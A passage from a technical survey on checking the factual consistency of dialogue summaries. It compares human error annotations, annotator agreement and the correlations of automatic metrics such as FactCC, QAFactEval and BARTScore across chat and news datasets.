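None of the four sentences follows from a single message, so a strict classifier rejects the true ones along with the false. Suppose it gives Ola's first two summary sentences 0.95 each and either version of the third 0.05. SummaC's average is then 0.65 for both the right summary and the wrong one. A lenient classifier might identify Kurt as the one asking for a call and treat "her" as whoever he is writing to, which would separate the two versions. But it would also accept a summary in which Kurt asks some other woman to call him. The only outright "can't" in the second chat is Marshall's reply to the first invitation, and a classifier that used it as support for "rejected"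 would be right for the wrong reason.

To check "Kurt" in "Kurt will call her", a question-answering checker generates the question "Who will call her?" The chat's only mention of a call is in Kurt's message, so an answering model that must pick words from the text is likely to return "Kurt". That matches the summary, and the checker misses the error. The question actually has no answer, because nobody has promised to call Ola. QAFactEval can mark a question as unanswerable, if its answering model recognizes the case. The correct summary has a different problem. To check "her", the question is "Who does Kurt want to call him?" The right answer is "Ola", which shares no words with "her", so the summary loses points even though it is true.

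FEQA and QAFactEval can miss the error in the Lilly and Marshall example for a different reason. They generate questions whose answers are names and noun phrases, and both summaries contain the same ones. "Who offered to treat Marshall?" gives Lilly for both summaries, and "Who did Lilly offer to treat?" gives Marshall. The summaries differ in one verb, which is never the answer to a question. A question about "he", such as "Who accepted?", might expose the mistake, but again only if the answering model returns no answer.

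Blocks of two messages would put the evidence together in both chats, because Ola's message comes directly before Kurt's and Lilly's offer comes directly before Marshall's refusal. They would fail on the eighty-three-year-old mother and on James's three proposals. FactCC and LLM judges take the whole chat as input, so they don't need to find a single matching sentence, but they still have to interpret the messages. Even with all four messages in view, Marshall's last one is a refusal only if Lilly is a woman, which a reader has to infer from her name because nobody in the chat says so.

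## Errors human readers find in dialogue summaries

Between 2021 and 2023, four research groups had people mark the errors in machine-written summaries of conversations. If conversation is harder than news, its summaries might contain more errors, different errors, or errors that even careful readers disagree about. Similar studies of news summaries allow a comparison on each point.

The summarizers were mainly BART, T5 and Pegasus, further trained on a dialogue collection. Large language models now do much of this work, so the error rates are a poor guide to summaries written today. They still matter for judging checkers, because researchers tested many checkers on summaries from these older models.

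### Four studies of chats and meetings

In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) drew up the first list of error types for dialogue summaries. Six of the eight types are factual errors: circumstantial errors (a wrong date, time or place), wrong references (a name or pronoun that points to the wrong person), object errors (the wrong thing), negation errors, tense errors, and modality errors (such as "is cancelled" for "may be cancelled"). The other two are missing and redundant information. They defined every type by comparison with the reference summary. For example, if Mohit asks Darlene about a test in the reference but Darlene asks Mohit in the model's summary, the error is a wrong reference.

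In a pilot on 19 SAMSum chats, missing information and wrong references together made up about 45% of the errors. Annotators then marked summaries of 100 SAMSum chats and 20 transcribed meetings from the AMI collection. On the chats, wrong references appeared in 25% of Pegasus's summaries, 37% of BART's and 46% of T5's, while no model had negation errors in more than 7% or tense errors in more than 3%. Object errors appeared in 2% to 10% of the chat summaries but 45% to 55% of the meeting summaries. With only 20 meetings, each summary accounts for five percentage points. Six of the seven annotators co-wrote the paper, which proposed a training method to reduce these errors, but they did not know which model had written which summary.

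Missing information is a matter of coverage and doesn't belong in a list of consistency errors, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*. They also object that a reference summary can itself be wrong. The CONFIT annotators could see the chat as well as the reference, so this second objection applies more to CONFIT's definitions than to the annotators' marking.

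Wang and colleagues studied 750 summaries, five for each of 150 SAMSum chats. Each set of five included the reference summary, one from BART, and three from versions of BART adapted to dialogue. Two people judged each summary, and a third decided when they disagreed about whether it contained an error. Depending on the model, 36% to 50% of the summaries had at least one error.

Human readers also found errors in 17% of the reference summaries. In SAMSum, one person wrote each summary and nobody checked it, and some of the errors were typing mistakes, which models rarely make. Ordinary BART had the lowest error rate of the four models. The versions adapted to dialogue had more word overlap with the references, but their error rate was about ten percentage points higher. One of them was the coreference model by Liu, Shi and Chen, who had reported that it was better at attributing actions to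 the right people.

The most frequent error was a wrong subject or object, followed by wrong details such as dates and places. Wang and colleagues attribute the subject and object errors to the way several speakers spread information over many turns, which makes it hard to work out who did what to whom. In one of their chats, Freddie asks "Nanna" whether she is coming to visit, and Winnie answers that "Nanna has broken her leg". Winnie is Nanna, referring to herself in the third person. One model wrote "Winnie's Nanna has broken her leg", treating Winnie and Nanna as different people.

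Zhu and colleagues judged single sentences instead of whole summaries. Their dataset, DiaSumFact, has 1,340 sentences from 475 summaries of SAMSum chats and QMSum meetings. For the meetings, they used only questions whose relevant passage was at most 700 tokens long, so the annotators never had to search a full transcript. About half of the questions on specific topics met this limit. They found errors in 33.3% of the SAMSum sentences and 41.9% of the QMSum sentences.

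Zhu and colleagues separate errors inside a single statement (the wrong participant, action or circumstance) from discourse errors. Discourse errors are pronouns with a wrong or missing referent and false links between statements, such as a wrong cause. Errors inside a statement account for 76.9% of the faulty SAMSum sentences and 58.9% of the faulty QMSum ones, while discourse errors account for 11.3% and 24.0%. QMSum summaries have longer sentences, averaging 25.7 tokens against 11.3 in SAMSum, and more often state causes. Discourse errors also include pronouns that models copied from the transcripts without their referents.

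Error rates varied widely among the summarizers. On SAMSum, 24.0% of BART's sentences contained errors, compared with 58.7% for a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from May 2022. GPT-3's errors were mostly extrinsic, while the other models' errors on SAMSum were mostly intrinsic.

In the largest of the four studies, *Reference Matters* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2023), college students annotated 4,000 summaries, half from SAMSum and half from DialogSum. The students marked the wrong words, chose an error type, and rewrote the summary with as few changes as possible. They found errors in 39.65% of the SAMSum summaries and 43.65% of the DialogSum ones. Because it was sometimes hard to decide where a wrong passage began and ended, Gao and colleagues later assigned error types by rule, from the difference between the original and the corrected summary.

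These rates depend partly on the annotators. For BART on SAMSum, Gao and colleagues found errors in 26% of summaries and Wang and colleagues in 36%. Zhu and colleagues found errors in 24% of sentences. Their SAMSum summaries average 2.6 sentences, so about half would contain an error if errors were spread randomly across sentences. The three groups used different samples and may have used differently trained copies of BART, but differences in how strict the annotators were probably explain some of the gap.

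### Error rates in news summaries

The main news counterpart is FRANK, a benchmark built from 2,250 machine summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*). Three crowd workers judged each sentence, and a summary counted as faulty if the majority found an error in at least one sentence. The workers also chose each error's type from a list that Gao and colleagues' students later used for dialogue.

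Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate the error types with a report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak. "The Ebola vaccine was rejected" is a predicate error, because the verb is wrong. Saying that the FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 is an entity error, and saying that it approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 is a circumstance error. A coreference error is a pronoun with a wrong or missing referent, such as a "they" that refers to nothing in the summary. Putting the steps of developing a vaccine in the wrong order is a link error. The remaining types are out-of-article errors, which correspond to extrinsic errors, and sentences too ungrammatical to understand.

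In an earlier news study, *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), nine crowd workers judged each of 300 CNN/DailyMail summaries, 100 from each of three systems. The table lists both news studies alongside the dialogue studies. It omits CONFIT because Tang and colleagues reported a rate for each error type but no overall rate.

| Study | Source texts | Unit | Lowest and highest system | All systems |
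|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falke and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | Summary | 8%, 26% | – |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | Summary | 23.8%, 74.8% | 43% |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | XSum | Summary | 83.7%, 96.9% | 92% |
| Wang and colleagues | SAMSum chats | Summary | 36%, 50% | – |
| Gao and colleagues | SAMSum chats | Summary | 26.0%, 51.2% | 39.65% |
| Gao and colleagues | DialogSum conversations | Summary | 31.2%, 58.0% | 43.65% |
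| Zhu and colleagues | SAMSum chats | Sentence | 24.0%, 58.7% | 33.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | QMSum meeting extracts | Sentence | – | 41.9% |

Error rates for dialogue summaries are close to those for CNN/DailyMail and far below those for XSum. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022, citing a range of 30% to 80% for news. The overall figures mix strong and weak summarizers, so a single model gives a better comparison. With the same list of error types, BART had errors in 23.8% of its summaries for CNN/DailyMail, 26.0% for SAMSum and 31.2% for DialogSum. At most, this suggests a slightly higher rate for dialogue.

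Even that small difference is unreliable, because the two news studies disagree with each other by much more. Both evaluate the same two summarizers on the same collection. Falke and colleagues found errors in 8% of the pointer-generator network's summaries and 25% of Bottom-Up's, while Pagnoni and colleagues found them in 26.5% and 62.6%. Falke and colleagues only asked workers whether each sentence was correct given the article. Pagnoni and colleagues gave workers a list of error types that included ungrammatical sentences and pronouns with no clear antecedent, so their workers had more to look for.

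News datasets also contain faulty reference summaries. The rate is 17% in SAMSum, while Maynez and colleagues found 76.9% in XSum. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate CNN/DailyMail summaries from 1 to 5. The reference summaries averaged 4.47 for consistency, below BART's 4.94, mainly because many contain links to other stories and click-bait that the article does not support.

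### Whether the errors are of different kinds

In 2021, Tang and colleagues argued that dialogue summaries, unlike news summaries, suffer most from the flow of conversation, informal exchanges and complex coreference. FRANK's results do not support this for coreference. Coreference errors were the most common type for BART on CNN/DailyMail, with a share of 33%, and had a share of 23% for BERTSum, another pretrained summarizer. Both figures are well above the 11.3% that Zhu and colleagues found on SAMSum for all discourse errors together. XSum has no discourse errors only because its summaries are one sentence long.

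The pattern may be due more to copying than to the source being a conversation. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail tend to copy whole sentences from the article, and the models trained on QMSum copied chunks of the transcript. In both cases, a pronoun can end up in the summary without the name it stood for. This happens less often with SAMSum because its summaries are short rewrites.

CONFIT's high rate of wrong references, up to 46%, does not contradict this, because its category includes swapped personal names, which Pagnoni and colleagues would call entity errors. Under the FRANK list, entity errors are common in both news and dialogue summaries. Their share is 36% across all the news models and 46% in DiaSumFact (256 of 555 errors).

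News summarizers also confuse who did what. One summary in Falke and colleagues' data attributes Jim Jepps's blog to Natalie Bennett, then leader of the Green Party in England and Wales. Another reads "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". Falke and colleagues list misattributed quotations and hypothetical events reported as fact among the common mistakes. Both also appear on lists of what is special about dialogue.

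The difference is clearer for verbs. Predicate errors made up 10% of errors in FRANK and only 4% for BART on CNN/DailyMail, but 19% in DiaSumFact (106 of 555). Some of this gap arises because DiaSumFact has no separate type for out-of-article material, so an invented action counts as a predicate error. However, Gao and colleagues kept the separate type and still found that predicate and entity errors were the two dominant types in dialogue. We would expect this if dialogue summaries mostly report actions such as offering and refusing, and it is a problem for checkers that only generate questions about noun phrases.

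The mix of error types matters because checkers catch some errors better than others. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) reports that three automatic measures tested on FRANK, including DAE and BARTScore, generally did worst on discourse errors. If error type alone determined how well these measures work, they should do better on SAMSum than on CNN/DailyMail, because SAMSum has fewer discourse errors.

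But two errors of the same type can differ in how much reading it takes to find them. The sentences about Prince George and Winnie's Nanna both contain entity errors. A single article sentence, which says that the duchess is expecting, is enough to show the first error. Nothing in Winnie's message contradicts the second, so a reader has to notice that Freddie calls the person he is writing to "Nanna" and that Winnie is the one who replies. None of the lists of error types records how far apart the pieces of evidence are, so these studies cannot show how often errors require this kind of reading.

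### How far readers agree

If trained people cannot agree on whether a sentence is wrong, a checker is unlikely to do well on it. The usual measure of agreement on labels is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Cohen's version is for two annotators and Fleiss's for more. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *CADS* (2024), a review of dialogue summarization research, notes that papers often leave agreement out.

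Zhu and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, but got no meaningful results even with strictly selected workers. Gao and Wan's attempt to crowdsource ratings of chat summaries also failed. Zhu and colleagues then recruited nine doctoral students in language processing and three master's students, who worked in six pairs. Agreement within the pairs, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 on whether a sentence contained an error and from 0.25 to 0.44 on the type of error.

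If both annotators in a pair mark 36% of sentences as wrong, which is about DiaSumFact's overall rate, they would agree by chance on 54% of sentences. A kappa of 0.49, the average of the six, then means that they agree on about 76%. Each pair later met with one of the authors to resolve their differences, and they reached agreement on 99.7% of sentences. Most of the disagreement therefore came from oversights or points that a discussion could settle, rather than from sentences with no right answer.

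For news, Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence contains an error. This is at the top of Zhu and colleagues' range, even though the news annotators were crowd workers with no special background. However, the workers had passed a qualifying test, and the researchers kept checking them with planted errors. The comparison modestly supports the idea that dialogue is harder to judge. The kappas for error type do not add to this support, because Pagnoni and colleagues' figure of 0.39 covers only sentences that all three workers had already called wrong, while Zhu and colleagues' figures also include disagreement about whether there was an error at all.

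Other agreement figures for news are no better than those for dialogue. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles for consistency, relevance, fluency and coherence. Agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. Expert agreement rose to 0.71 after the experts saw each other's scores and reviewed the ratings on which they differed most. The correlation between average crowd and expert ratings was close to zero. For example, some crowd workers marked a correct summary down for consistency because it repeated itself.

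Consistency is the easiest of these qualities for experts to agree on. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that agreement among the SummEval experts was 0.798 on consistency and only 0.398 on relevance. Agreement can be equally good for meetings. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), raters of meeting summaries reached an alpha of 0.839 on factuality, the highest of seven qualities. These ratings were on a scale, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a near miss, so they are not comparable with DiaSumFact's yes-or-no judgments. They are still evidence that people can agree about the facts in a conversation.

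Wang and colleagues gave a different reason for using only two annotators and a referee, citing Falke and colleagues as showing that a kappa of 0.75 takes at least 12 annotations per summary. But Falke and colleagues found substantial agreement with far fewer. They labeled 50 news summaries themselves, collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence, and measured how well the pooled crowd labels matched theirs. Agreement was already substantial with three workers and leveled off with nine, at a kappa of 0.74. This measures how well a crowd reproduces expert labels, not how well individual annotators agree with each other, so it does not show how many trained readers a chat needs. Crowd workers also made mistakes on news summaries. When Falke and colleagues showed them a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, they preferred the incorrect one in 16.1% of the pairs.

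Pronouns cause some of the disagreement among annotators. In FRANK, when two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues explain that someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and doesn't notice that the summary doesn't identify them. The same should happen with chats, whose readers have to work out many more pronouns before they reach the summary, but nobody has measured whether it happens more often with chats than with news articles.

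### What unreliable labels do to a checker's score

A checker's score counts every wrong label against it if the checker gets the item right. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent sentences, annotators mislabel a share $e$ of each, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the checker's. A checker whose true balanced accuracy is $B$ will then appear to have

$$B' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2e)\left(B - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

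A checker that is actually 80% accurate would appear 77% accurate if 5% of the labels were wrong, and 71% accurate if 15% were wrong. If the first set were news and the second dialogue, the checker would seem six percentage points worse on dialogue even though its true accuracy was the same on both.

Wrong labels lower a checker's measured accuracy much more when inconsistent sentences are rare. If 15 of 100 sentences are inconsistent and annotators mislabel 10% of each group, they will on average label 22 sentences inconsistent, of which only 13.5 really are. A perfect checker catches those 13.5, or 61% of the 22, and passes 98% of the sentences labeled consistent, so its balanced accuracy is 80%.

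The formula assumes that annotators and checkers make mistakes independently. If both overlook the same pronouns with no clear referent, the wrong labels make the checker look better than it is. Annotators can also disagree at first and still produce correct final labels. DiaSumFact's annotators often disagreed but then discussed their differences, so its final labels are probably much more accurate than its kappas suggest.

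In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in four existing consistency datasets. They had several language models label the data again, and two of the researchers re-examined every item on which the models and the original label differed, without knowing which label was which. In a sample of 160 XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues' data, 16.9% of the original labels were wrong, as were 21.2% in a set of chatbot replies that people had checked against a source passage. Correcting the labels raised the language models' measured performance by up to 15%.

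*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares news with conversation more closely than the earlier study. Seo, Han and colleagues drew 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, used language models to flag doubtful labels, and examined the flagged items by hand. They judged 6.7% of all items mislabeled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabeled items and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically as a checker, fell from second to fifth among nine. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, rose from third to second. They examined only items where language models disagreed with the label, so they could not find mistakes that the models shared with the annotators. This probably favors language models in the corrected ranking.

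Their counts for individual datasets do not show that dialogue labels are worse. Of roughly 100 items from each collection, they found 12 ambiguous for CNN/DailyMail, 9 for XSum, 13 for the MediaSum interviews and 11 for the MeetingBank council meetings. Correction and removal reduced the number of "unsupported" labels most for CNN/DailyMail, from 47 to 21. The number fell from 50 to 31 for MediaSum, from 50 to 33 for MeetingBank, and from 50 to 49 for XSum.

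Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of the items they collected because the statement could not stand alone, for example when it began with an unexplained "This". This filter may remove more statements from conversations than from news, including some of the hardest cases. Wrong labels among the remaining statements would lower scores on CNN/DailyMail at least as much as on interviews and meetings, so they cannot explain why a checker does worse on the conversations.

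## Agreement between automatic scores and human ratings, on news and on dialogue

*DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) compared 18 kinds of automatic measure with human ratings of chat summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri and colleagues) had done the same for news two years earlier. The two studies suggest that most measures rank summarizers less well on dialogue than on news. But each ranking covers at most 16 summarizers, and the pattern is different when the measures are compared on individual summaries.

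### Human ratings of 1,400 chat summaries

Gao and Wan collected 14 summaries for each of 100 chats from the SAMSum test set. One was the human-written reference summary, and the other 13 came from summarizers. Nine of these were pretrained models such as BART, and two were older neural networks. The last two copied turns from the chat, one taking the first three and the other the longest three.

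Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 for consistency, relevance (whether it captures the key points), coherence and fluency. Five crowd workers first rated each summary, and the work was finished in a day. Their average scores for the 14 sets of summaries were nearly equal, although copied turns and human-written summaries should have scored highest on consistency. Gao and Wan therefore discarded these ratings and hired three college students, checking each student's ratings of the first 140 summaries before letting them continue. The students took about ten days.

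When two students gave a summary the same score and the third gave a different one, Gao and Wan dropped the third as noise. Among the consistency ratings, this cut 4,200 scores to 3,360, so 60% of the summaries lost a score. Gao and Wan report an alpha of 0.67 for the remaining ratings, which overstates how much the students agreed, because the two scores left for each summary that lost one always match. The filtering could also remove the score of a student who was the only one to notice a swapped name.

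The table gives Pearson correlations between some of the measures and the students' consistency ratings. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with the reference summary. BERTScore does much the same but gives credit for words of similar meaning. SummaQA blanks out names in the chat and has a question-answering model fill them in from the summary. BLANC measures how much the summary helps BERT predict blanked-out words in the chat.

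| Measure | Compares the summary with | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | chat | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| SummaQA (model's confidence) | chat | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore (source to summary) | chat | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| BLANC ("help" version) | chat | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| DAE | chat | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| FactCC | chat | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-1 | reference summary | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| FEQA | chat | 0.32 | 0.16 |
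| BERTScore (F1) | reference summary | 0.28 | 0.24 |

FEQA is designed to measure consistency but does worse at it than plain word overlap, while it correlates at 0.84 with fluency. FactCC and DAE, the two entailment checkers, rank in the middle. Gao and Wan suggest that this is because both were trained on text very unlike chat and have to check a summary one sentence at a time.

The order of the metrics changes at the summary level, which is the level that matters when deciding whether to trust a particular summary. QuestEval no longer ranks first, and FactCC falls well below ROUGE-1. But ROUGE-1 has an unfair advantage here because the reference summary is one of the 14 candidates. It matches itself perfectly, and the students gave it one of the highest average ratings.

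### How much 14 points can show

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation, here one over only 14 pairs of numbers, is to transform the coefficient $r$ into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.30 for $n = 14$. One then goes 1.96 standard errors either way and transforms back. FactCC's 0.46 gets a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with no relationship at all and with a strong one. QuestEval's 0.85 gets an interval from 0.58 to 0.95. Gao and Wan's own tests agree with this. Of the 32 consistency coefficients they report at the system level, they mark five as significantly different from zero, and those of FactCC, DAE and FEQA are not among the five. The order of these three checkers in the table means very little.

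The choice of summarizers matters as much as their number. The students' average consistency ratings were 1.57 and 2.10 for the two older networks, between 3.31 and 3.94 for the nine pretrained models, and 4.09 and 4.39 for the two copying methods. The copying methods were rated highest because a copied turn can hardly misreport the chat. They have the lowest ROUGE-1 scores, though, because their output looks nothing like a third-person reference summary.

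Gao and Wan publish every system's average rating and average ROUGE-1 score, so the correlation can be recomputed for subsets of the systems. They report a correlation of 0.42 over all 14 sets of summaries. Without the copying methods and the reference summaries, the correlation over the remaining eleven is 0.99. Most of that comes from the two weak networks, but over the nine pretrained models alone it is still 0.86. Anyone who wanted to rank BART-like summarizers of chats by consistency in 2022 could therefore have used ROUGE-1 with fair success, although the published 0.42 does not show this.

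The same averages also cast doubt on QuestEval's first place. Across the 14 sets, the students' ratings for consistency and relevance correlate at 0.99, so a measure that correlates with one will also correlate with the other. QuestEval's correlations are 0.85 for consistency and 0.83 for relevance. QuestEval, SummaQA and BLANC all reward a summary for containing what the chat contains, which is closer to coverage than to consistency. They may have done well because the summarizers that added unsupported content also left things out. The two qualities are easier to separate in *SummEval*, where their averages correlate at about 0.75.

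### The same measures on news

In *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues had three experts rate 16 news summarizers for the same four qualities. Its correlations can't be compared directly with Gao and Wan's, because *SummEval* reports Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than Pearson correlations on the same data. For BLANC, *SummEval* reports a Kendall correlation of 0.56 on news, and Gao and Wan report a Pearson correlation of 0.54 on dialogue, so the similar figures don't show similar agreement with human ratings.

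Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, calculated Pearson's coefficient from the same news ratings, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Measure | CNN/DailyMail, system level | SAMSum, system level |
|---|---|---|
| SummaQA (model's confidence) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| FactCC | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| METEOR (word overlap, allowing synonyms) | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
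| BLANC | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| MoverScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Thirteen measures appear in both studies, and all thirteen agree less with human ratings of consistency on chats than on news. With Pearson's coefficient used for both studies, BLANC does better on chats for relevance (0.60, against 0.47 on news) but not for consistency. This corrects Gao and Wan's remark that BLANC and some other measures that use the source perform better on dialogue than in *SummEval*.

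Measures that rely on reference summaries had an advantage on news, where Fabbri and colleagues supplied eleven references per article, compared with SAMSum's one. News summarizers also copy a great deal. Fabbri and colleagues found that the average length of the copied passages in a summary, which is not a factuality measure, correlated with consistency at 0.65 by Kendall's tau, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-1. On CNN/DailyMail, taking the first three sentences of the article gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.40, about the same as many neural summarizers, because the reference summaries resemble the article. On SAMSum, copying three turns gets 0.30, while BART gets roughly 0.5. ROUGE-1 therefore puts faithful copying at a disadvantage on SAMSum but not on CNN/DailyMail, because SAMSum's reference summaries differ so much from their sources. The reference summaries in XSum, a news dataset, also differ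 greatly from their sources.

FactCC, SummaQA and BLANC use no reference summaries, so this explanation doesn't cover them. Of the three, FactCC drops the most from news to chats. Its interval on news, from 0.39 to 0.90, overlaps nearly half of its interval on chats, and a standard test for the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.27. A different sample of summarizers could easily produce a gap of that size.

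The Pearson coefficients for news have a weakness too, because they depend heavily on two summarizers. Twelve of the news summarizers received average consistency ratings of 4.8 or more, and only two fell below 4. A measure that gives those two low scores will have a high Pearson coefficient, however it scores the rest. MoverScore's Pearson coefficient is 0.56, but its Spearman coefficient, which uses only the order of the summarizers, is zero.

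For single summaries the comparison reverses, and twelve of the thirteen shared measures correlate better with human ratings on chats than on news. On news, Deng and colleagues report correlations of 0.18 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for SummaQA and 0.22 for BLANC. On chats, Gao and Wan report 0.33, 0.39 and 0.45 for the same measures. The two calculations may differ, since Gao and Wan correlate within each chat and then average, while Deng and colleagues say only that they correlate over generated samples. The news ratings are also bunched near 5, which leaves little variation for a measure to match. The one exception is FactCC, which scores 0.33 on news summaries and 0.19 on chat summaries, and is lower on chats at both levels. It was trained on altered CNN/DailyMail sentences, and this is the pattern one would expect if its trouble were mainly domain shift.

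### CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum in one table

*ED-FAITH* (Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li, 2022) reports Spearman correlations for two kinds of news and one kind of dialogue in a single table. It compares BARTScore with CTC, Deng and colleagues' checker, which estimates whether the source supports each word of a summary. It also adds T0-Score, a likelihood checker like BARTScore that uses T0, a general language model trained on many different tasks.

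The BARTScore row in their table mixes versions. Its SAMSum figure, 0.34, belongs to a BARTScore that Huang and colleagues had retrained on SAMSum itself, with planted errors as bad examples. The CNN/DailyMail figure of 0.38 is the one Yuan and colleagues published for the ordinary version trained on CNN/DailyMail. The XSum figure of 0.17 also fits the ordinary version, for which Yuan and colleagues report 0.18 by Pearson's coefficient. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues give the ordinary version's score on SAMSum, and it is 0.18. With that added as a row, the table looks like this:

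| Checker | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| BARTScore, as Huang and colleagues print it | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| BARTScore, ordinary version throughout | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| T0-Score (11 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

CTC supports the view that dialogue is harder than news. The 0.43 that Deng and colleagues report is for the version trained on CNN/DailyMail, and the version trained on XSum reaches at most 0.12 on chats. The ordinary BARTScore does about as badly on chats as on XSum, and T0-Score does twice as well on chats as on XSum. All three metrics do best on CNN/DailyMail, so dialogue will look harder than news on each of them if CNN/DailyMail is the only news dataset in the comparison.

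Agreement can vary greatly even within news. Yuan and colleagues compared the ordinary version of BARTScore with human ratings that Wang, Cho and Lewis had collected in the same way for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The Pearson correlation was 0.74 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.18 on XSum. For ROUGE-1, it was 0.34 and −0.01.

Some of XSum's difficulty may come from its human ratings. The XSum column in Huang and colleagues' table probably uses Wang, Cho and Lewis's ratings, which cover only one XSum summarizer, so a checker gets no credit for telling good summarizers from bad ones. The ratings behind the other two columns cover 16 news summarizers and six chat summarizers. If the XSum column does use those single-summarizer ratings, it is a harder test than the SAMSum column for a reason unrelated to the difference between news and dialogue.

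### The dispute over CONFIT's ratings

Huang and colleagues took their SAMSum ratings from Tang and colleagues' *CONFIT*, whose annotators also scored each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues, in their 2022 study of errors in chat summaries, object that *CONFIT* compares generated summaries with reference summaries "without referring to the whole dialogue". If that were right, the SAMSum column would measure resemblance to reference summaries, 17% of which contain errors by Wang and colleagues' count.

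*CONFIT* says in its ethics statement that each rater examined "the full context (dialogue, generated summaries, and reference)" and that the scores concern faithfulness, not general quality. However, seven of the paper's eight definitions of error types refer to the reference summary, and missing information counts as an error.

One of *CONFIT*'s worked examples suggests that this affected the scores. In the chat, Ernest is relieved to hear that the car somebody has crashed into isn't Mike's. All six summaries leave out his relief, and the rater marked each as missing information. Tang and colleagues say this is why no summary of that chat received a perfect faithfulness score. Under the definition of consistency that most researchers use, leaving out his relief doesn't make a summary inconsistent. Raters marked missing information in between 44% and 63% of the SAMSum summaries, depending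 on the model, so these omissions may have lowered a large share of the scores.

This would favor measures that compare a summary with the reference summary, and such measures score surprisingly well in Huang and colleagues' results. On SAMSum, BERTScore has a Spearman correlation of 0.30 and ROUGE-1 has 0.25, both ahead of the ordinary BARTScore at 0.18 and CTC at 0.12. On news, the ordinary BARTScore leads with a Spearman correlation of 0.38 in Yuan and colleagues' results, compared with 0.16 for ROUGE-1 and 0.11 for BERTScore.

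The objection can't explain everything, because ROUGE-1 also beat FactCC and DAE at the summary level in Gao and Wan's data, where the students judged consistency against the chat. SAMSum's reference summaries may be better guides than CNN/DailyMail's, which contain links and click-bait. Still, some of CTC's fall from 0.43 to 0.11 probably comes from the change from ratings of consistency to ratings of something broader.

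### GO FIGURE

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) had already tested ten measures on news and chats, and found less difference between the two than the later studies did. They took 500 reference summaries from each of XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum and planted up to one, two or three errors in each. Some errors changed entities, such as a wrong name or "he" for "she", while others negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. A valid measure should give lower scores as the number of errors goes up.

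FEQA's average scores show the general pattern:

| Planted errors | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 37.6 | 55.4 |
| Up to three entity errors | 15.8 | 25.1 | 29.6 |
| Up to three other errors | 26.1 | 35.6 | 52.3 |

Entity errors cut FEQA's score by 43% on XSum, 33% on CNN/DailyMail and 47% on the SAMSum chats. Other errors cut it by 5% to 7% on all three, as expected, since FEQA's questions cover only names and noun phrases. By this test, FEQA is at least as sensitive on dialogue as on news. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L (which measures the longest shared sequence of words) did better on chats. Gabriel and colleagues computed both against the source text. Adding negations and reversed adjectives raised the scores on the two news collections but correctly lowered them on SAMSum.

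Gabriel and colleagues report most of these trends as correlations close to −1, but each is calculated from only three averages, one for each number of errors, and three points can easily fall near a straight line. For example, BLANC's coefficient of −0.99 on XSum had a p-value of 0.09. The test also checks only whether a measure's average moves in the right direction, so a measure can pass and still be useless for judging any one summary.

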